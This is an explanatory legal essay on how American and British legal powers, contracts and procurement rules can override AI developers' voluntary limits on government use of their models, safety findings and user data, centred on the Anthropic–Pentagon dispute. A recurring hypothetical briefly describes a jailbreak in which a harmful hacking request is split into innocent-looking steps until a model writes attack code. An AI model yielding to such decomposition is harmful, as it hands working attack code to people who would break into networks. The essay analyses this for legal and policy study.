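# Legal powers that can override voluntary limits on government use of AI information

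## What is a voluntary limit on government use, and what can override it?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence let governments use their models, and sometimes also provide copies of the models, safety test results, customer records or their engineers' time. They often attach a purpose limit, which is a condition that the information or service be used only for stated purposes, or not for named ones. For example, a defence ministry may be allowed to use a model to analyse foreign intelligence but not to watch its own citizens, or an official may be allowed to use a test report to fix a weakness but not to exploit it. The limit is voluntary in that no law obliged the developer to ask for it or the government to accept it. Unlike other customers, however, a government can order the company to act, exclude it from public contracts, or change the law that governs them both.

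### The usual forms

Most purpose limits sit in a usage policy, the part of a developer's contract that lists forbidden or permitted uses of its model. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had a special version for work with the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), that version permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers faced. It had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Companies that rent out computing power write similar terms. Microsoft's *Statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025) confirms that its standard terms forbid customers to store phone calls gathered by mass surveillance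 of civilians. An "any lawful use" clause (also worded "all lawful uses") instead lets the government use a model for anything the law allows.

A testing agreement lets a government body examine a model, often before the public can use it. NIST, the American standards agency, announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. By May 2026 its testing centre, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations and signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers frequently reduce or remove the safeguards on models they give CAISI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, because testers need to see what a model can do without them.

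Confidentiality terms often accompany such testing. They restrict who may see the material, but a permitted reader can still use it for a purpose that the developer dislikes. Companies also make public promises to their users. Apple's assurance that only the customer can open certain encrypted backups became the subject of a dispute with the British government in 2025.

Suppose a developer's staff discover a way to make their model help with hacking. The model refuses a plain request to break into a company's network, but when a user splits the request into a dozen innocent-looking steps, it writes working attack code. The developer sends a government testing body a write-up, with the prompts and the code, "for defensive use only". The testers may check other models for the same weakness and warn the owners of networks at risk. An intelligence service that breaks into foreign networks would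 find the write-up just as useful, and its staff might work alongside the testers. Evaluators from across the American government can take part in CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's announcement doesn't set terms for what those evaluators may later do with what they learn.

### Five kinds of AI information

"AI information" here means whatever a government may want from a developer. It covers five different things, and a legal power that applies to one may not apply to another.

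Model access means sending a model questions and receiving answers while somebody else runs it. A tax office whose staff summarise letters through a developer's website has model access, and the developer can watch for misuse and close the account. Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it without the developer. A testing body that loads a copy of the model onto its own classified computers has the weights. A developer can lose control even when the customer never receives a copy of the model to keep. For example, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once it was running on Pentagon systems, or see what officials typed into it.

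The hacking write-up is a safety finding, which is a result, usually from testing, about what a model can do or how its safeguards fail. A safety finding may be short enough to e-mail, and people who have read it can't be made to forget it. Governments have demanded such findings before. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, required developers to report on training runs, model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the order relied on the information-gathering part of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

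User data is what customers type and the records a company keeps about them, such as a suspect's stored conversations with a chatbot. The relevant promise is usually one the developer made to the customer. Engineering help is work the company's staff would have to do for the government, as when the FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write custom software to unlock iPhones.

A compulsory power is a legal power to order a company to act, with penalties for not complying. The table lists the main American and British legal instruments that affect AI developers. The last one works by exclusion and does not require anyone to hand anything over.

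| Instrument | What the government does with it | What it mainly reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Rated order (US, Defense Production Act) | Places an order that the company must accept and serve ahead of other customers | Model access |
| Allocation (US, Defense Production Act) | Directs who receives materials, services or facilities, and on what conditions | Model access, arguably weights |
| Directive (US, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, or FISA) | Requires a provider, in writing, to help collect a foreign target's communications | User data |
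| National security letter (US) | Demands certain customer records for the FBI, without a judge and usually with a secrecy order | User data |
| Technical capability notice (UK) | Requires an operator to keep or build the ability to carry out surveillance warrants | Engineering help, and user data through it |
| National security notice (UK) | Requires an operator to take steps that the minister considers necessary for national security | Engineering help |
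| Supply-chain-risk designation (US) | Finds that a supplier endangers national security systems, and excludes it from contracts | Nothing directly; it puts pressure on the supplier |

Only an "electronic communication service provider" can receive a Section 702 directive, and it is unclear whether an AI developer is one. Export controls, which let a government refuse permission to send technology abroad, are another source of pressure. Safety findings don't fit any of the rows well. An American agency that wanted the hacking write-up would more likely use the reporting power behind Biden's order or an ordinary subpoena.

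### Why a promise does not excuse a company from an order

A company's promise to someone else does not excuse it from obeying a valid order. The classic American authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1972 decision in *Branzburg v. Hayes*. The Court refused to excuse reporters who had promised their sources secrecy from testifying before grand juries, the panels of citizens that investigate crimes. It reasoned from the rule for ordinary citizens, whom the Constitution does not protect from having to tell a grand jury what they learned in confidence. In a footnote, the justices quoted the standard treatise on evidence, which says that "no pledge of privacy nor oath of secrecy can avail" against a court's demand. They added that English courts in the seventeenth century had occasionally taken a different view, out of regard for obligations of honour among gentlemen.

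Two parties can agree on their duties to each other, but their agreement cannot reduce the duties either of them has to the state. If it could, anyone could escape a subpoena by signing a confidentiality agreement with a friend. For this reason, lawyers commonly include an exception in such agreements for disclosures that the law requires.

*Branzburg* concerned testimony, however, and does not settle whether a government may make a company build something or sell on new terms. A company facing such an order can argue that the statute does not authorize the order, that officials skipped a required step, or that the order violates the Constitution. In one of the iPhone cases, Rozenshtein recounts, a magistrate judge in New York turned the government down because it was asking for authority that Congress had chosen not to give it. A developer defending a purpose limit against a compulsory power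 will usually need an objection like these, because the promise alone is not enough.

The problem also arises when the government itself made the promise. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that agreements between a government and a vendor bind only the parties that signed them. In the hacking example, the testing body promised defensive use. If an intelligence service has its own legal power to demand documents, it may well argue that it made no such promise.

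### Contract, statute and technical design

How well a voluntary limit holds depends largely on whether it is contractual or technical. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit", and the company had no technical means to enforce them. A contractual limit works as long as the government chooses to honor it. If the government breaches it, the limit works only if the developer learns of the breach and can get a remedy in time.

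A statute binds the government whether or not a developer asked for it, and it lasts until the legislature changes it. The Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the American military for domestic law enforcement, would apply to soldiers using an AI model even if the contract never mentioned policing. But statutes have gaps. *All Lawful Use*, a long Astral Codex Ten blog post on the Pentagon's contracts, found general law on the use of armed force but nothing specific to autonomous weapons beyond the Pentagon's own policy, chiefly its Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon can rewrite that directive, so an "any lawful use" clause gives only as much protection as current law and policy do, which on some subjects is little.

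OpenAI tried to guard against later rule changes in its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so a later change would not widen what the Pentagon may do. This is sensible drafting, but the protection is only as strong as any other contractual promise.

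The same agreement also relies on technical design. OpenAI's models stay in the cloud, where the company runs its own "safety stack", including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden requests), and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the officials. Tillipman thinks these controls may achieve what contract wording cannot, because they can stop a forbidden use as it happens. She adds that it is unclear whether the filters or the words "all lawful purposes" prevail if the filters block something the law permits. For user data, the nearest equivalent is encryption for which the company holds no key.

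A system's design protects only what the developer continues to run, and a government with the power to demand engineering help can require the developer to change that design. Design does almost nothing to protect a safety finding, because once the testers have read the hacking write-up, no classifier can stop them from sharing it with a colleague in another agency.

### Four ways a limit can fail

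A government may compel the developer. In the hacking example, an agency would order the company to supply the write-up again without the condition, or to have its engineers extend the method to new targets. The agency may not need to issue the order. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who observes that a power that might apply can give the government enough leverage to get results by consultation. A developer unsure of winning in court has reason to settle before going there.

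A government may instead leave the limit in place and exclude or penalise the developer until it gives way. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 after the company refused to drop its last two restrictions. Federal courts have since reached opposite results on two parallel designations, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Such pressure can affect a company's whole business, even when the disputed term is narrow. In the hacking example, a dispute over a few pages of test results could put the developer's cloud contracts at risk.

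A government can also break an agreement, or read it in a way the developer never intended. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbade this, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. According to the legal publication Lawfare, Microsoft cut off some of the services used by the unit on 25 September, after finding evidence that supported parts of the report. Microsoft had the means to act, but it opened the review because journalists had published the allegations.

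Reinterpretation is harder to detect because the government can claim it has kept its word. OpenAI's amended contract bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. Tillipman notes that this wording may not cover information about particular Americans that turns up as a by-product of a broader task. She adds that the government interprets such words first, and is often the only one interpreting them at the time of use, while a contractor's remedies tend to come months or years later. "Defensive" is at least as open to interpretation as "intentionally". An agency that breaks into a criminal gang's servers to prevent an attack could plausibly call the operation defensive.

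Finally, a government can get the same thing from someone else. Unit 8200 appears to have moved its data out of the country within days of the *Guardian*'s report, weeks before Microsoft withdrew the services, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, which reproduces the newspaper's account, reports that neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment. How easily a government can switch sources depends on what it wants. Few companies can supply a leading model, and only one company holds a given customer's chat history. A safety finding is easier to replace, because a rival's model may have the same weakness and an agency with capable testers might rediscover the hacking method itself, particularly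 once it has heard that the method exists.

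## What binds an agency that has agreed to a limit?

An American agency that accepts a purpose limit in a contract is legally bound by it, and the developer can sue the United States if the agency violates it. But courts rarely order the government to comply with such a limit. They award money instead, often years later, and the developer may struggle to prove that the agency's misuse of its model caused a financial loss.

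### Suing over a broken limit

Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. Congress gave that consent for contract claims in the Tucker Act, which sends all but the smallest to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award damages, but it can't issue an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it) except in a few cases, mostly disputes over who should have won a contract. Ordinary district courts can issue injunctions against agencies, but they have generally read the Tucker Act as barring injunctions that merely enforce a contract. The Supreme Court leaned the same way in *Department of Education v. California* (2025), a dispute over cancelled teacher-training grants. A developer has a better chance of an injunction if it can base its claim on a statute or the Constitution, as Anthropic did when it sued over its exclusion from federal work.

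Suppose a Pentagon office pays for a year's access to a model and uses it to compile profiles of Americans, which the usage policy forbids. Contract damages are meant to put the developer where it would have been if the office had kept its word. But the developer has received every payment, so it appears to have lost nothing. It may have lost customers over the news, but it would have to prove how many, and that both sides could have foreseen the loss. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court agreed with a bondholder that the government had broken its promise to repay him in gold, but awarded him nothing because he couldn't show that the paper dollars on offer bought any less.

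In the meantime, Tillipman explains, a developer with a standard federal contract must typically keep working and seek relief afterwards through the Contract Disputes Act process. A serious enough breach by the government can release the contractor, but a contractor that stops work and then loses the dispute is itself in default and may have to pay for the government's replacement. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were "other transactions", a flexible type of agreement for research and prototypes that falls outside the standard procurement rules. The Contract Disputes Act doesn't cover these, so each company has only the dispute procedure and termination rights it negotiated.

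OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the Pentagon violated the terms. In *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026), Tillipman cautions that this right depends on the contract's provisions for giving notice, fixing the breach and resolving disputes, none of which OpenAI has disclosed. Termination would also come after the forbidden use had happened, and the government might not accept it. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was available.

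The way an agency buys a model affects whose terms prevail. An agency that buys ordinary commercial software starts from the seller's standard terms, including the usage policy, and has to negotiate any broader permissions. In an "other transaction", all terms are negotiable. Sometimes the developer has no contract with the agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a defence software company, and it was the Pentagon's "platform partners" who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. A subcontractor generally can't sue the government directly, so if a military user had broken the policy, Anthropic's clearest claim might have been against its own business partner.

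An agency that dislikes a limit can also lawfully end the contract. Standard federal contracts let the government terminate for convenience, which means at any time because that suits the government. The agency pays for the work done and the cost of winding down, but not the profits the contractor expected from the rest, and courts intervene only if officials acted in bad faith or clearly abused their discretion. The agency can then buy from a company that doesn't ask for the limit. In the Anthropic litigation, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and look for another vendor.

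### When the government changes the rules

A government may pass a law that interferes with a contract it has already made. Courts handle such cases under the sovereign acts doctrine. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man who had bought silk from the army's Ordnance Department sued because it arrived late, after the price had dropped. The federal agency then running the railways had stopped carrying anyone's silk by freight. The Supreme Court rejected his claim, holding that the United States as a contractor isn't liable for obstacles that result from its "public and general acts as a sovereign".

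The Court narrowed this defence in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators had persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress abolished the treatment in 1989, and some of the rescuers no longer had enough capital to stay open. Seven justices held the government liable. Justice David Souter reasoned in the lead opinion that the government can't escape its contracts through a law whose substantial effect is to release it from them. He read the regulators' promise as something like insurance. Congress could still change the law, and the banks could not get the old rules back, but the government had to compensate them for their losses from the change.

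The distinction could matter a good deal for AI contracts. If Congress gave military agencies wider power to analyse Americans' location data, an agency that had promised not to use a certain model for domestic surveillance could still keep its promise by doing the analysis with other software, so the new law would be a poor excuse for a breach. If Congress instead voided every restriction that AI companies place on the military, *Winstar* suggests that the companies could claim damages, but the restrictions would still be void.

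### Patents, copyright and trade secrets

A software company can often sue for copyright infringement and get an injunction when a private customer uses its product outside the licence, but it can't get an injunction against the United States. Under section 1498 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, a patent owner whose invention the government uses without permission can sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation" (GovInfo, *Patent and copyright cases*). The copyright provision, which FindLaw reproduces, makes a suit for compensation the "exclusive action" and also covers contractors who infringe with the government's authorization or consent.

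If an army laboratory with a licence for five machines copied a model onto fifty, the developer could ask to be paid for the other forty-five, but the laboratory could keep using the extra copies. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, since they are produced by a training process rather than written by a person.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation under the Fifth Amendment if it takes them. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data about its pesticides. It objected when the agency proposed to use the data in judging other companies' applications and to disclose some of it. Monsanto's claim depended on the law in force when it submitted the data. It had a claim for data submitted from 1972 to 1978, when a statute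 guaranteed confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets, but it had no such guarantee for data submitted earlier or later. The Court also refused an injunction, because Monsanto could sue for compensation.

A developer that gives a testing body its hacking write-up under a signed confidentiality agreement is in roughly the position of Monsanto in the middle years. One that emails the write-up to a friendly official with "for defensive use only" at the top is in a much weaker position. Even the careful developer might recover little, because compensation depends on the secret's commercial value, and most of that value may survive if an intelligence service uses the method quietly against a foreign network and no competitor learns of it.

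### Once one agency holds a finding

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal business secrets that they learn on the job. It applies to disclosure "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law" (quoted in the law blog Written Description, 2022). Companies can't sue under the Act, but in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) the Supreme Court let them challenge a planned disclosure in a district court as unlawful agency action. This is one of the few ways to get an injunction. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), a federal appeals court let a maker of navigation equipment sue this way when the Coast Guard was about to release technical data that the company regarded as its own. The court rejected the government's argument that the case was really a contract dispute.

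But the Act restricts disclosure, not use. If the testing body's own staff used the hacking write-up to attack a foreign network, they would break the promise of defensive use without disclosing anything.

The words "authorized by law" also leave agencies considerable room to share information with one another. The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department whose legal advice agencies treat as binding, has considered the point several times. Its *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999) advised that a housing-finance regulator could pass companies' proprietary data to certain other financial regulators. An earlier opinion, *Inter-Departmental Disclosure of Information Submitted Under the Shipping Act of 1984* (1985), concluded that the Federal Maritime Commission could give other departments certain information about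 shipping companies' agreements, even though a statute barred the Commission from giving it to the public.

According to the Justice Department's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981), intelligence agencies could receive confidential export data if the Secretary of Commerce determined that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest, and the president could direct the Secretary to decide that way. CAISI, the American testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department, but that statute wouldn't cover a finding that a developer volunteers, because it isn't export data. A later opinion, quoted by the blog emptywheel (2011), asserts that the president may receive any foreign intelligence the government holds that he needs for his constitutional duties, even where a statute restricts its use. Foreign intelligence would not normally include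 a weakness in an American model, but it might include evidence that a foreign group was exploiting the weakness.

Justice Department lawyers have occasionally concluded that a specific statute can bar one agency from passing information to another. The Justice Department (1980) cited its own opinion from three years earlier, which read a car-safety statute as forbidding the road-safety agency from giving manufacturers' trade secrets to the Federal Trade Commission. Usually no such statute protects a finding that an AI developer shares voluntarily, so the developer can rely only on the Trade Secrets Act and its contract.

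It is unclear whether that contract binds a second agency. The defendant in the Court of Federal Claims is always the United States, so a promise by "the Government" could cover every agency. But officials can bind the government only within their authority, and in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court put the risk of a mistake about that authority on the private party. A CAISI official probably has no authority to promise what the National Security Agency (NSA) will do. Standard wording may not help either, because the Pentagon's usual "limited rights" clause for technical data restricts release outside the government but allows use throughout it. Forbidding the first agency to share the finding at all is more promising, because the official who signs can at least make commitments for that agency.

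Some safety findings reach the Pentagon under contracts with openly military aims. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. All four 2025 agreements provide for two-way information sharing. The companies agreed to brief officials on how their newest models perform and to take part in "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". One stated purpose of the agreements is to improve "military advantage", so an official who used a briefing to plan an offensive operation could argue that the department had paid for that use.

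### Finding out about a breach

A developer can't use any of these remedies if it doesn't know about the breach. In August 2026, a federal judge wrote that Anthropic's military usage policy was purely contractual and that the company couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used its model (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything.

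The government had argued that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk because it had a back door into its deployed models, but retreated from that claim when it had no evidence to counter Anthropic's. The lack of such access helped Anthropic in court, but it also leaves the company unable to police its own policy. The Intercept reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

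That leaves a developer to rely on journalists, whistle-blowers and business partners. Even asking about a use can be risky. In its memorandum against Anthropic, the Pentagon complained that the company's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the complaint referred to one executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei had already assured the department that the company did not object to that use. Other developers who read the memorandum could reasonably decide not to ask.

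OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect, because the company runs the model in its own cloud and expects to be able to "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits. But if one of its cleared engineers saw a forbidden use on a classified network, the engineer could not simply tell a reporter or a colleague without a clearance. A lawsuit might also fail if the developer needed classified logs to prove a breach. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court ruled that neither side could obtain relief because the contractors' defence depended on state secrets.

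### A flat prohibition or a recital of the law

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, whether or not the law allowed them. A court applying a flat prohibition like this asks what the words mean and what the agency did. Such a prohibition is still hard to draft, because "mass" and "autonomous" need definitions and a commander may want an exception in an emergency. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, testified that its leaders had proposed that the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He treated this as a demand for a role in operational decisions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policies.

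A contract can instead allow "any lawful use" and name the statutes and policies that apply. A court has to determine what these rules allow before it can decide whether anyone broke the contract, and until then the agency acts on its own reading of them.

The recital does give OpenAI a claim it would otherwise lack. Tillipman explains in Washington Technology that the company generally couldn't go to court to defend the Fourth Amendment rights of strangers whom the Pentagon had searched illegally. If the contract requires compliance with the Fourth Amendment, however, OpenAI can call the same search a breach of contract, though it would have only the weak remedies that any contractor has.

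Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered in January 2026 that all Pentagon contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman reads this as covering safety filters as well as contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has since proposed a similar clause that would bar AI systems from refusing work because of the vendor's policies.

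### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI has published part of its contract, but nobody has published comparable text from the other two contracts. The weapons clause in the OpenAI excerpt applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". In a July letter to Hegseth about the contracts, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The standard in the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which isn't obviously the same as control. If the Pentagon decided that its policy did not require human control of a certain weapon, the clause would not prohibit using OpenAI's model to direct it.

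OpenAI's claim that the contract applies today's rules even if they later change is also hard to confirm. The excerpt dates the directive (25 January 2023) but not the surveillance laws it names, and Washington Technology calls this limited support for the claim. Whether the claim is true depends on wording that OpenAI has kept private.

The surveillance terms improved in March 2026, when OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence under which the department "understands" the limit to prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. Warren notes that the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal details, and much of that buying is probably legal, so the new sentence does more than restate the law. It gives OpenAI a nearly flat prohibition on this one subject, though the word "deliberate" weakens it. The Pentagon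 also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The published wording does not cover a report that another military office writes with the model and then sends to the NSA.

Under OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon first decides what is lawful, and a court might decide later. OpenAI also has some practical control, because it claims "full discretion" over the filters in its cloud. It is unknown whether OpenAI would keep that discretion in a direct conflict with the Pentagon. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the February contract it gave The Intercept.

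Another document in the same release defined the models OpenAI was to deliver as having "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI insists that the Pentagon proposed the phrase and that OpenAI refused. On either account, the Pentagon wanted the filters loosened, and OpenAI's limits depend heavily on those filters.

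Google's terms look weaker, though the evidence for them is thin. The company confirmed in April 2026 that it had amended its contract to give the Pentagon access to its models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The technology publication The Information reported the wording, and The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that the phrase "any lawful government purpose" rests on one anonymous source. The newsletter Memorandum quotes the reported text as saying the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. Contract lawyers generally write "shall not" to forbid something, and "should not" reads more like advice.

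Google reportedly gave up any right to "control or veto" lawful government operations. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that the company agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If these reports are right, the Pentagon decides what is lawful and can have the safety settings changed accordingly. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

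Little is known about the limits in xAI's contract beyond what one official has written. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, State Department official Jeremy Lewin wrote that xAI and OpenAI had both accepted contracts that refer to existing legal authorities and include "mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms". But The Next Web describes xAI as having signed without apparent restrictions. If Lewin's account is right, the Pentagon would again be the first to decide what those authorities allow, and it isn't known whether xAI can block anything. The xAI and Google papers released to The Intercept contain no oversight section, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the government had not yet handed over the companies' contracts for classified networks.

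On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including all three of these, for "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks. Warren complained that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing else about the terms. She asked Hegseth for the full text and asked whether all eight companies had signed agreements with the same wording.

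## Can the Defense Production Act force a developer to supply a model without its limits?

The Defense Production Act might allow this, but no court has ruled on the question. The Act clearly lets the US government get priority over other customers for a model that a developer already sells. It may also let the government require the developer to supply that model without the usage policy, because the president can set conditions when he directs who receives a service. An order to retrain the model without its safeguards would be harder to defend. The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, but there is no public record of a formal order.

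### Priority, acceptance and allocation

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War, so that factories would fill military orders before civilian ones. Title I contains its main compulsory powers. Section 4511(a), in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president require a company to perform any contract he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before its other work. To secure that priority, he may also require the company to accept the contract, if he finds that the company can perform it. Such an order is called a rated order.

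The same section lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities", and he may do so "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. An allocation doesn't depend on a contract. In a copper shortage, for example, the government could tell a mill to send 60% of its output to shell makers and the rest to firms wiring hospitals. Congress added "services" to the list in 1991. Without that word, the government would struggle to apply this power to a model that runs in the developer's own data centre.

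The Act's priority and acceptance powers don't cover employment contracts, so the government can order a company to do a job but can't use the Act to make an engineer stay and do it. The president also can't control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting military needs any other way would cause real hardship. That restriction would rarely help an AI developer, because an order to supply one more customer doesn't control the rest of the market.

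Presidents delegate these powers. The Pentagon can rate its own contracts, but according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the Commerce Department administers the system. Commerce would also handle an allocation of most commercial services. Under its rules, it will allocate only when rated orders can't meet the need or would badly disrupt the economy, and it will spread the burden equitably among suppliers. An allocation aimed at one AI company because of its contract terms would fit those rules poorly.

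### Grounds for refusing a rated order

A company that receives a rated order has a short period, counted in working days, to accept or reject it in writing. Normally it must accept. The Commerce regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, which FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders* reproduces, forbids a company to charge more for a rated order than for a comparable ordinary one, or to impose different terms. But a company may refuse in a few cases, including these:

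- The buyer won't meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for an item that the company doesn't supply or a service that it doesn't perform.
- The order is for something that the company makes only for its own use, and it has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

A usage policy looks like an established term of sale if every customer must accept it, and less like one if the developer rewrites it for each large buyer. A supplier also loses these grounds if it discriminates among customers. Because Anthropic had a special policy for the Pentagon, government lawyers could have argued that its terms were always negotiable.

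All these grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, says the government may try to overrule a company that objects, and he thinks litigation is realistic if neither side backs down, according to Courthouse News. Commerce can remove a defence that exists only in its own regulation, but it can't give the president more power than Congress did. A developer that lost such a defence would have to argue that the statute itself doesn't authorise the order.

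### Penalties, and protection for companies that obey

Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under Title I faces up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but its executives would take the threat of prison seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that disobeyed the injunction would be in contempt.

Section 4557 shields a company from damages and penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If a developer delayed a hospital chain's requests to serve the Pentagon and so broke a guarantee about response times, the hospitals couldn't recover damages. The developer therefore can't plausibly resist an order by arguing that compliance would expose it to lawsuits from other customers.

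The Act's protection from liability may also cover companies that yield to informal pressure. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline had won more than $24 million from an aircraft maker that delivered its jets late. The maker blamed the delays on military work for the Vietnam War, which officials had often given priority through informal requests rather than formal orders. A federal appeals court overturned the award and held that such requests could excuse the delays. A developer that complies with a request made by telephone might have the same defence, so it would have one less reason to insist on a written order that it could challenge.

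The government doesn't promise to cover a company's losses, however. In the 1960s it used the Act to buy Agent Orange, a herbicide that chemical companies made to a formula the military prescribed. Veterans sued the makers, who settled for $180 million. When two of the makers asked the government to reimburse their costs, the Supreme Court refused in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), reasoning that the Act gives companies immunity from liability but doesn't require the government to reimburse them. A developer that supplied a model for military targeting under a rated order could likewise have to bear the cost itself if victims sued and it settled.

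### The power to demand information

Title VII separately lets the president use regulations, subpoenas and inspections to obtain information "necessary or appropriate" for administering the Act, which includes studying whether American industry can support national defence. Wilful refusal to comply is also a crime. Before using this power, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and establish that no other agency already has adequate data.

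A company can ask for confidential treatment of the information it hands over. Officials may not publish or disclose that information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule can go to prison. Like the Trade Secrets Act, the rule restricts disclosure but not use. The developer of the hacking write-up could have it treated as confidential, but could not attach the condition "for defensive use only".

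### How presidents have used the Act

The largest use of allocation was the Controlled Materials Plan of 1951, which divided steel, copper and aluminium among military and civilian manufacturers by quarterly quotas. Officials have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whose work Rozenshtein discusses. Baker describes its broad wording as something "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Priority ratings, by contrast, are routine. By a commonly cited estimate, the Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, and some are for software.

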